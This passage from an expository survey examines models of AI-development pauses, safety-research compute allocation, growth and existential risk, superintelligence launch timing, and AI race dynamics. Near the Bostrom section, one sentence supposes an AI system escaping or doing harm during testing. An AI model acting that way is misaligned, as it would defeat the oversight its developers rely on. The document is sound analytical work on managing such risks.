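If safety research produces no useful knowledge, m is zero and each month of a pause adds w to the cumulative hazard. The step risk is still there when development resumes. Amodei raised this objection to the 2023 proposals.

Slowing down has the same weakness. Gan models a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares that leaves 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and stretches development from 18 to 30 months. If safety research does nothing, this rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones.

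A complete pause can do better if computing power keeps growing while the company waits, as it does in the scenario, where it doubles every six months. When the company returns to its usual share of capability research, it has more computing power than when it stopped, so it moves through the later levels faster and spends less time with the most dangerous models. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard during the wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. The risk falls from 75 to about 70 percent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises the risk, because the models in use by then are so dangerous that waiting adds more hazard than it later removes.

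This benefit depends on the assumption that a company can train a stronger model quickly without adding danger. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused during an international agreement could lead to very fast and dangerous progress once the agreement ended. A planner who shares that worry should not count catching up as a benefit of pausing.

### Promising both safety and speed

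Suppose a regulator wants to promise that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and, to keep a rival from overtaking, that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Gan asks how productive safety research must be for the regulator to keep both promises.

The scenario sets a hazard ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times that ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, even 30 months is too short, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

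That calculation leaves no computing power for development, so Gan also works out a policy that a company could follow. The company puts everything into safety research for the first 12 months. By then its computing power has grown fourfold, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, while the rest still goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At exactly 69 percent, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Between 57 and 69 percent, it is unclear from Gan's results whether any policy would work.

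Under this guarantee, customers would receive no service from the company's models for two and a half years, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received.

How productive research must be for the policy to keep both promises also depends on how much early knowledge carries over to later models. If half of it is lost, research has to be more productive than Gan assumes. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 50 and 59 percent, but customers lose 43 percent of five years' services.

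If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. The policy does much better because it keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

### Whose computing power should pay for safety

A company can also do more safety research without pausing, by taking computing power from its customers or from capability research. In his companion paper, Gan asks which of these options reduces hazard more per unit of service that customers lose.

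Taking computing power for safety work from capability research also hurts customers, because it delays both better models and the day when development is complete and its computing power is freed for other uses. Whether to take it from customers instead depends on how much of the freed power could serve them. In the main scenario, taking it from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of all computing power after development ends. They start with 45 percent. If they could use everything freed from capability research, their share would rise to 95 percent, and the power for extra safety work should come from them. If the freed chips were unsuitable for serving customers, their share would stay at 45 percent, and some of the power should come from capability research as well.

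The answer also changes once capability research takes about 64 percent of the computing power, because a cut causes less delay when that share is large. Gan notes that in one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, capability research should give up some of its share even if customers could use all the freed chips. A regulator willing to let customers lose more service should also take more computing power from capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more as their share shrinks.

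If the regulator allows customers to lose services worth about two months of the development period, taking computing power only from customers, mostly early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point.

This early spending is the opposite of Grossman and Shapiro's advice to spend more as a project nears completion. Their project is worth nothing until it is finished, so some of the spending can wait. In Gan's model, in contrast, safety knowledge reduces the danger as soon as researchers acquire it, so a month's delay means a month without that protection. Computing power also becomes more valuable to customers as the models improve, so taking it from them early does less harm.

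The two papers use the same scenario, which allows a rough comparison of paying for research with buying time:

| Policy | Delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| More safety research, at customers' expense | None | 51% |
| Pause at the start, with the usual share of safety research | 12 months | 40% |
| Pause at the start, with capability computing power moved to safety | 12 months | 15% |
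| All computing power on safety for a year, then all that development can spare | 12 months | 2% |

Extra time helps more than extra computing power in this scenario, and the two together help far more than either alone. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a company learns from watching its models in use, and that computing power has diminishing returns for the other half. Putting 20 times the usual computing power into safety research therefore makes safety learning only 2.7 times as fast. If returns diminished less, extra computing power could replace more of the time.

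Moving the computing power is also harder in a company than in a model. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from capability research, since much work mixes both. It would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code. Under this rule, a company would pay the whole cost of its capability research but share the benefit with its competitors.

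### The number that nobody has measured

Gan's 8.3 percent a month is based on a guess that the AI Futures Project offered as an example, and there is no measurement to use instead. Changing the overall level of danger would matter less. Gan cites forecasts well below 75 percent, but finds that keeping both promises takes the same productivity if the ceiling falls in proportion to the danger.

The planner could try to lower the risk from 75 to 10 percent by pausing at the start and moving capability computing power to safety. By Gan's formula, the pause would have to last between 14 and 15 months at the assumed productivity, two and a half years if productivity were half that, and nearly six years if it were a quarter. Nobody knows the true productivity, and a fourfold difference in it is enough to produce a gap as large as the one between Amodei's year or two and Lifland's many years. At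 a quarter of the assumed productivity, even an endless pause would leave a risk of about 5 percent, because hazard from the existing models would build up while researchers were still learning to control them.

The same uncertainty applies to smaller steps. If every company matched Anthropic's six-week delay and kept up its usual safety research, the delay would remove about 11 percent of later hazard at Gan's assumed rate, but only about 1 percent at a tenth of that rate.

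If better evidence let a regulator rule out any productivity below the assumed rate, seven and a half months of learning would be enough to keep both promises, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent. Part of any pause should therefore be used to find out how much safety the research is producing and whether methods that work on today's models still work on stronger ones.

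## When does faster technological progress reduce total risk?

A pause in AI development can lower the risk from AI if people learn enough about safety while it lasts. The effect of slowing technological progress in general is harder to judge. The biology that could help a terrorist design a virus also produces vaccines and quicker ways to spot an outbreak, so slowing the whole field delays both the danger and the protection.

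In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a planner can choose only how fast technology advances and has no separate safety project to fund. Technology passes through a sequence of levels, each with its own hazard rate, which reflects everything people can do at that level, from making pathogens to detecting them.

### Adding up risk by level instead of by year

Let A be the level of technology, λ(A) the hazard rate at that level and v(A) the speed at which technology moves through it. Moving up by a small amount dA takes dA/v(A) years, and the world faces the hazard λ(A) for that long. The cumulative hazard is therefore

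H = ∫ λ(A)/v(A) dA,

added up over every level from today's onwards. Doubling the speed through some range of levels halves the risk from that range and leaves the rest of the sum alone, because technology still has to pass every other level.

In this model, a temporary acceleration of progress never reduces the chance of long-run survival. If H is finite, the world has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and the acceleration raises it. If H is infinite, catastrophe remains certain because the acceleration subtracts only a finite amount from H.

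A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make the total hazard, H, finite when it would otherwise be infinite. Suppose the annual hazard starts at 1 percent and falls in inverse proportion to the level of technology. If technology rises each year by 2 percent of its starting level, the chance of surviving is 22 percent over 1,000 years and 7 percent over 10,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. If technology instead compounds at 2 percent a year, H levels off at 0.5, and the world has a 61 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

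Stopping technological progress permanently raises total risk, because it leaves a constant hazard that, however low, eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might well be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and dirty industrialisation again.

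### An example with three levels

Suppose the world spends 50 years at today's level of technology, with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and then 50 years at a more dangerous level, with a hazard of 1 percent a year. After that it reaches a level with no hazard. The cumulative hazard is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, which gives a 58 percent chance of reaching safety. The table compares other speeds of progress. It also gives the value of the future to an impatient planner and a patient one, with u constant at 1.

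| Path | Chance of reaching safety | Value at a 2% discount rate | Value at a 0.1% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at today's level | 0% | 47.6 | 500 |
| Normal speed | 58% | 43.9 | 604 |
| Double speed through today's level | 59% | 41.4 | 610 |
| Double speed through the dangerous level | 74% | 45.4 | 755 |
| Double speed through both | 76% | 43.8 | 768 |

Doubling the speed through today's level brings the start of the dangerous level forward to year 25. The chance of a catastrophe in the next 50 years rises from 5 to 24 percent, and people living through those years would probably call the acceleration a terrible mistake. Yet the acceleration slightly raises the chance of reaching safety, because the world spends 25 fewer years at today's level and the same time as before at the dangerous one. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the possibility that growth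 often only appears risky in this way.

The patient planner does best by moving quickly through both levels. The impatient planner prefers to stop where the world is now, because the catastrophe that stopping eventually guarantees would take 1,000 years to arrive on average. The table leaves out the higher consumption that progress brings, which would count against stopping. In this model, people who worry about the distant future have the strongest reason to speed technology up, though they often want to slow it down.

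If the last level is not safe, the speed of progress affects only when the catastrophe happens. With a permanent hazard of 2 percent a year at the third level, the world lasts 115 years on average at normal speed and 84 years at double speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when long-run survival is impossible.

### Protection that arrives on its own timetable

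The argument for speed depends on the assumption that danger and protection accelerate together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policies and tools that do not depend on technology make the world safer on a fixed schedule. The hazard is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, so the hazard is proportional to (1 + t)^(k−2).

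The cumulative hazard, H, is finite only if k is below 1. If the hazard starts at 1 percent a year and k is ½, H is 0.02 and the world has a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. If k is 1½ instead, catastrophe is eventually certain. The hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of surviving is 54 percent over 1,000 years and 14 percent over 10,000.

The three-level example shows the same reversal. Suppose safety arrives in year 100 whatever the state of technology, perhaps because a treaty takes that long to negotiate. Doubling the speed of progress through today's level would then keep the world at the dangerous level for 75 years instead of 50, and the chance of reaching safety would fall from 58 to 46 percent. Halving the speed would keep the world at today's level until safety arrived and raise the chance to 90 percent.

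A planner therefore needs to know what determines when protection arrives. In Gan's model, a pause can help because safety research continues while capabilities stand still. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say that supporting vaccines while discouraging methods for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

### Why a richer society might buy more safety

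If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up looks reckless without a reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety.

In the fuller version of their model, technology at level A would allow a consumption of A, but society keeps only a share x of this. It gives up the rest to reduce the danger. The hazard is proportional to

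A^α · x^β,

so it rises with technology and falls as society gives up more. They assume that β is larger than α. This means that a society could always lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

How much consumption a society gives up to lower the hazard depends on γ (Martin and Pindyck's η), which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. In a poor society, an extra dollar matters a great deal and the future is worth comparatively little, so people give up no consumption and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, they start to give up consumption, and eventually the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that gets worse and then better as a country develops.

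Once people are giving something up, the best policy keeps the hazard at

λ = C^(1−γ) / (βV),

where C is actual consumption and V is the value of the future. If γ is above 1, C^(1−γ) shrinks as consumption grows while V levels off, so the hazard falls towards zero and long-run survival is possible. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow, and catastrophe remains certain.

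One illustration sets γ to 1.5 and assumes that technology grows at 2 percent a year and that the planner also discounts at 2 percent. The hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 more years and then declines, which gives a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by 10 years of progress would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In the long run, the hazard falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. Long-run consumption grows at 0.8 percent a year instead of 2, and the share of possible consumption that goes to safety approaches 100 percent.

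Faster growth in the future also makes people more careful now, because they have more to lose. But if a short boom comes before the turning point and leaves later technology unchanged, it raises the hazard while it lasts without bringing safety any sooner.

Some evidence fits the idea that safety is a luxury. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But most of this spending protects people from ordinary illness and accidents, so it is weak evidence that governments will pay to prevent something that has never happened.

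### Doubts about the model

Aschenbrenner posted the first draft of this work online under his first name, as *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). Thorstad considers the model the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but he has three objections, according to the *Summary* of his later paper. First, the draft treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. Second, it assumes that enough safety work will reduce the risk. Third, even if the model is right about what society should do, real societies may not do it.

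Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands Thorstad's criticism. It makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which answers his first objection. His second still applies, because β > α is an assumption, and without it catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. No one has estimated α or β for extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose both values, along with the scale of the hazard, partly to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

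The objection about real behaviour affects the numbers most. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, if society never gave up any consumption, the hazard would keep growing by 2 percent a year with technology, and the chance of surviving the next 200 years would be 7 percent. They acknowledge that bad policy could weaken or reverse the benefit of acceleration, and cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments' present response is far from the best one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that slowing technology would reduce the risk only if policy failed severely and lastingly.

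Faster technology can make catastrophe more likely even if the government doesn't completely ignore the danger. Legislatures may tighten the rules at a pace that depends on elections and negotiations, however rich the country is, so protection doesn't arrive any sooner when technology speeds up.

### Danger from the steps themselves

Speed has a different effect on step risk, the danger of moving to a new level. If this part of the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress, then dividing by v, as before, gives a risk per new level proportional to v^(ζ−1).

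If ζ is 1, ten dangerous experiments carry the same total risk whether scientists run them in one year or in ten, as in Jones's Russian roulette models of technological development. If ζ is above 1, going faster adds risk, for instance because hurried laboratories skip tests. If ζ is below 1, running experiments at the same time is safer than running them one after another.

Most technologies probably carry both state and step risk. Suppose that, at the present speed, each new level takes 10 years and exposes the world to a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percentage point in total. The step itself adds another 0.25 points, and ζ is 2. At v times the present speed, the risk per level in percentage points is

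1/v + 0.25v.

The risk per level is lowest at twice the present speed, where it is 1 point instead of 1.25. If the step risk at the present speed were 4 points, the planner should instead move at half the present speed, which would lower the risk per level from 5 points to 4.

The best growth rate is positive in both cases, because state risk would build up without limit if progress stopped. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Web Smith quotes a passage that explains why in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers. Step risk that rises faster than the growth rate can cap the best rate, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

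A positive rate rules out stopping forever, but it doesn't show that the best speed is higher than the present one. Smith therefore goes too far in treating this as an argument against slowing down. When step risk is large, the best speed is lower than the present one. If there were no state risk, stopping before the next dangerous step would be safest.

With good policy, faster progress lowers total risk in a wider range of cases. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, once society is already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in their illustration. Faster progress makes each year more dangerous, so people protect themselves more. They warn that this result relies on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing waste water for new viruses. Protective equipment doesn't qualify,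 because each laboratory needs its own.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy asks whether a funder should make science as a whole more productive, for example by paying for trials of better ways to award grants. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, and his preferred estimate is that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. But faster science may also bring forward a "time of perils", which Clancy defines as a sudden rise in the yearly danger from engineered viruses. He concentrates on biology because universities still make most of its fundamental advances, while companies drive progress in AI.

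Clancy takes the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated 59 questions about long-run risks. Half were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting events in the near future, and half were experts in the relevant subjects. They made forecasts alone, discussed them first within their own group and then in mixed groups, and revised them. The table gives the final median forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The last two columns show them as average yearly hazards.

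| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2030–2050 | Hazard per year, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% | 0.36% | 0.05% |

The experts' forecasts imply a dangerous period that mostly ends by mid-century, and hurrying makes sense in that situation. However, they also imply that the hazard from natural pandemics falls by about two-thirds after 2050, so some of the overall decline may come from how people answer questions about distant dates.

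Clancy first leaves out any danger to civilisation as a whole. In that case, faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers kill less than about 0.15 percent of the population a year, or roughly 12 million people today. He finds the tournament forecasts are well below this level. The result holds under different assumptions about population growth, the effect of science on health, and when the danger begins.

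Even a small chance of ending civilisation can change whether faster science is worthwhile. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. With the experts' figures, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold would be far higher. It would be at least 14,000 years if it rises in proportion as the extinction risk falls.

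A planner who discounts at 2 percent values a safe future at 50 years of u, so even the experts' forecasts would not justify holding science back. At 0.5 percent, a safe future is worth 200 years of u, and the decision depends on whether the planner believes the experts or the superforecasters. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. They have the better record on short-term questions, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction. The tournament's prizes for accuracy also apply only to events up to 2030.

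Clancy also describes a case in which faster science would be a serious mistake. AI might provide a defence against engineered viruses, and AI progress may depend little on the academic research that the funder speeds up. Faster biology would then make these viruses possible sooner without speeding up the defence, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample.

The obvious remedy is to speed up only the useful science. Clancy quotes John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for more than perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that keeping them apart for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

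### Superintelligence as both danger and cure

Bostrom applies the same kind of reasoning to a single technology, superintelligence. In his paper, the main danger of waiting is that about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. A superintelligent system might prevent most of these deaths if it worked as intended, but it might kill everyone if it failed.

The simplest version compares launching such a system now with never launching it. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, the average would be about 1,400 years. A launch with a chance p of killing everyone therefore lengthens the average life if

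(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any p below 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent, or 67 percent if life afterwards is also twice as good.

Waiting is a third option, because safety work can lower p. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and s the rate at which safety work reduces p. A short delay costs the lives of people who would otherwise have reached the launch, and it gives everyone else a safer launch and a little more ordinary life. The costs and benefits balance when p has fallen to

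(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s).

With Bostrom's life expectancies, m₀ is 2.5 percent a year and m₁ is 0.07 percent. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, people should wait about nine years and launch when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year, they should wait about four years and launch at 3 percent. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch at once, because too many would die before waiting made much difference. Bostrom also finds that delays are longest at intermediate rates of progress.

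His conclusions change only moderately when he adds more detail. Discounting later years of life usually favours a longer wait, though it favours a shorter one if life after the launch would be much better than life now. People who value a tenth extra century less than the first should also wait somewhat longer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Under Bostrom's model, never launching superintelligence would also be best if the initial risk were extremely high and safety work achieved almost nothing. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how high the risk is and how much safety work can reduce it.

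### Whose deaths count

The high levels of acceptable risk depend on what Bostrom calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction is terrible on this view because everyone alive would die, and the loss of later generations doesn't count.

A planner who cares about humanity's long-run survival would ignore ordinary deaths in this calculation, since they do not end civilisation. Binder describes such a planner, whose only worry about waiting is that something else will cause extinction first. With the same safety progress as in the nine-year case and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, that planner waits until the risk falls to about 1 percent, which takes 38 years if it starts at 50 percent. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but notes that his 2003 paper found that very long delays could be justified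 on that view.

Even for people alive today, the model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years. But the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people's risk of death is low now and rises later. At the actual death rate, the acceptable risk in the case with 10 percent yearly progress would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent, and it would rise as today's population aged.

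Existing people also have conflicting interests. With the same rate of safety progress, someone with 10 years left to live should accept a risk of 48 percent, compared with only 11 percent for someone with 70 years left. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have less to lose and less time to wait. A medical breakthrough that greatly slowed ageing without requiring superintelligence would favour a later launch, because people could wait decades for safer AI and still expect to be alive.

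### Move fast, then pause

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the most capable AI systems quickly, then wait a few months or years before full deployment. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to make only moderate progress before those systems exist, because researchers must work on weaker ones. Once they have the real system, he expects progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then increasingly slow.

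Gan's main scenario favours a pause at the start, although Gan credits Bostrom with the idea that a later pause can be worth more. In Gan's model, each new system is already in use and creates hazard while researchers study it. In Bostrom's, researchers hold the finished system back, so a pause adds mainly the ordinary risks of waiting. Bostrom's late pause would be less attractive if the system could escape or do harm during testing.

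The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. Bostrom models a decision-maker who thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. The probability of failing a safety test equals the true risk. If safety doesn't improve between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches early after repeated passes and keeps working after repeated failures. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to let a failed test delay them.

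Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. It could also push the work into military programmes or less cautious countries, or turn into a permanent ban. He does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. His own plan has a similar weakness, because it asks developers to race until the system is ready and then stop when the temptation to use it is greatest.

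## What changes when rivals share the danger?

Bostrom's plan to develop quickly and then pause is hardest to follow when a rival is close behind. A planner who acts for everyone counts all the danger that development creates and all the benefit of removing it. A developer with rivals must take the hazard they create as given. If it pays for a protective breakthrough that everyone can use, it also receives only part of the benefit. The same free-rider problem holds back clean-energy research. Gan treated a rival's progress as a fixed deadline by limiting delay to 12 months, but real rivals respond to each other.

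### An example with two developers

Suppose two AI developers each earn 1 a year while the world survives, and both discount at 2 percent. Each developer that races adds 0.5 percent a year to the hazard, and one that holds back adds nothing. If only one races, it takes customers from the other and earns 1.3 a year, while the other earns 0.7. Each developer's future is worth its income divided by the sum of the discount rate and the total hazard. The table also shows what happens if racing is more dangerous.

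| Hazard per year from each developer that races | Both hold back | Only one races: value to the racer | Only one races: value to the other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 52 | 28 | 33.3 |
| 1% | 50 | 43.3 | 23.3 | 25 |
| 2% | 50 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 16.7 |

In the top row, each developer gets 50 if both hold back and 33.3 if both race. Yet each does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 52 instead of 50 if the other holds back and 33.3 instead of 28 if the other races. So both race, although a planner in charge of both would have them hold back.

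If each racer adds 1 percent, each developer does best by matching the other. Racing together and holding back together are then both equilibria, since neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. If each racer adds 2 percent, each developer should hold back whatever the other does. Greater danger favours restraint here because holding back lowers the hazard at once, and because extra customers are worth less to a company whose income may soon end.

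Safety spending can respond differently. Suppose both developers race in the top row, and one finds a way to make its own systems safe without slowing down. This raises the value of its future by 6.7. The rival also gains 6.7, but the developer has no reason to count that gain. If the rival added 5 percent a year to the hazard instead of 0.5, the developer would gain only about 1 from the same measure. The rival's hazard acts as a background hazard, so a developer that expects a rival to cause an early catastrophe should spend less on making its own systems safe.

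Rivals may also fail to buy a breakthrough that would protect them both, even when their combined gain exceeds its price. If it removed all the hazard in the top row, each developer would gain 16.7, so neither would pay a price of 20 alone, although together they would gain 33.3. In the middle row, each would gain 25, so either would pay if it were sure that the other wouldn't, but each has a reason to wait for the other to pay.

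### Speed at the expense of safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the first formal model of an AI race. Each of n teams chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will work without disaster if the team wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to μ and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, halving enmity reduces the chance to zero, but if enmity stays at 1 and both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to 67 percent. No catastrophe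 can happen in the model before a team wins, so the teams neglect safety only because of rivalry.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, add market structure. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes them favour speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether AGI becomes safer or more dangerous depends on which side of that critical size the market is on. Merging firms or limiting their resources can therefore help in some markets, but neither is a general remedy. The danger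 in this model also comes from reaching AGI, so competition leads firms to neglect safety.

### Does a shared catastrophe cancel out?

In the two-developer example, enough danger made both developers hold back. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference in a race to deploy AGI, because a developer suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys first.

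Suppose the first to deploy wins a prize V at a cost of I, and the loser gets nothing. Deployment is safe with probability π. Otherwise each side suffers a loss D. The developer that deploys expects

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the one that waits expects −(1 − π)D. The term with D appears in both, so it drops out when the developer compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π.

If π is 80 percent, I is 10 and D is 200, each side is willing to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5. A developer without rivals would wait until the prize exceeded 62.5, when deploying becomes worth more to it than doing nothing. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If D doubles to 400, the upper limit rises to 112.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5, so developers deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

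The algebra is right, but it assumes that the same disaster is equally likely whoever moves. Let π′ be the chance that the world avoids disaster if the developer holds back. The D terms then no longer cancel, and deploying first is better when

V > (I + (π′ − π)D)/π.

| Chance of avoiding disaster if the developer holds back (π′) | Smallest prize worth racing for, D = 200 | Smallest prize worth racing for, D = 400 |
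|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | Below 0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 100% | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The size of the disaster matters in every row except the second. If holding back makes disaster less likely, a worse disaster deters deployment. In the last row, the rival would not deploy at all, and the developer should behave as if it had no rivals. In the top row, the developer believes its rival is more careless, so a worse disaster makes it more eager to deploy first, even if the prize is worthless.

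Tan recognises both exceptions. In a nuclear standoff, waiting means survival, so the prospect of a more destructive war deters a first strike. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival gains from going first. Tan calls this gain a saviour premium, and it grows with D. Two developers can each think they are the safer one, and then fear of catastrophe makes both of them hurry.

The exact cancellation also depends on timing. Tan assumes that more research time makes deployment safer, but compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now. Suppose instead that the rival would take another year, and that safety research cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth in that time. π′ is then 82 percent, and the smallest prize worth racing for rises from 17.5 to 22.5 when D doubles from 200 to 400, so the size of the disaster matters again, though not very much. Tan's claim is therefore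 best read as a warning about the last days of a close race between equally careful developers, when holding back would change only who causes the disaster.

Rivalry alone causes the haste in this model, since nothing can destroy the world before someone deploys. Tan notes that the result holds however patient the developers are, which distinguishes it from the impatience that Growiec and Prettner describe. The remedies therefore change the payoffs. A liability that only the deploying side pays doesn't cancel out, and sharing the prize equally removes the reward for going first. The liability would have to be 2D to match the choice of a planner who counts both sides' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global disaster.

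### When mutual restraint can last

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) centers on the option of waiting for safety to catch up. Two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. The hazard is zero while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, the hazard can grow as the leader moves further ahead. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

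A firm's own development at full speed makes its profits grow at rate α, and a rival's makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed, or pace themselves by advancing together with the threshold. Because the hazard from racing may rise over time, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally attractive. The outcome depends on this rate:

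- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the circumstances is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth both firms get when they race together instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, each would rather race even if the other races too. The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the hazard is larger than this, a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because the leader avoids the danger until the rival catches up.

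Suppose full speed adds 10 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 9 percent from its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. The limits are then 0.5 and 5 percent a year. If safety advances at nine-tenths of full speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 1 percent, because the firms give up less growth by pacing. Faster safety progress and greater danger therefore both make restraint easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms care more about the dangerous years at the end.

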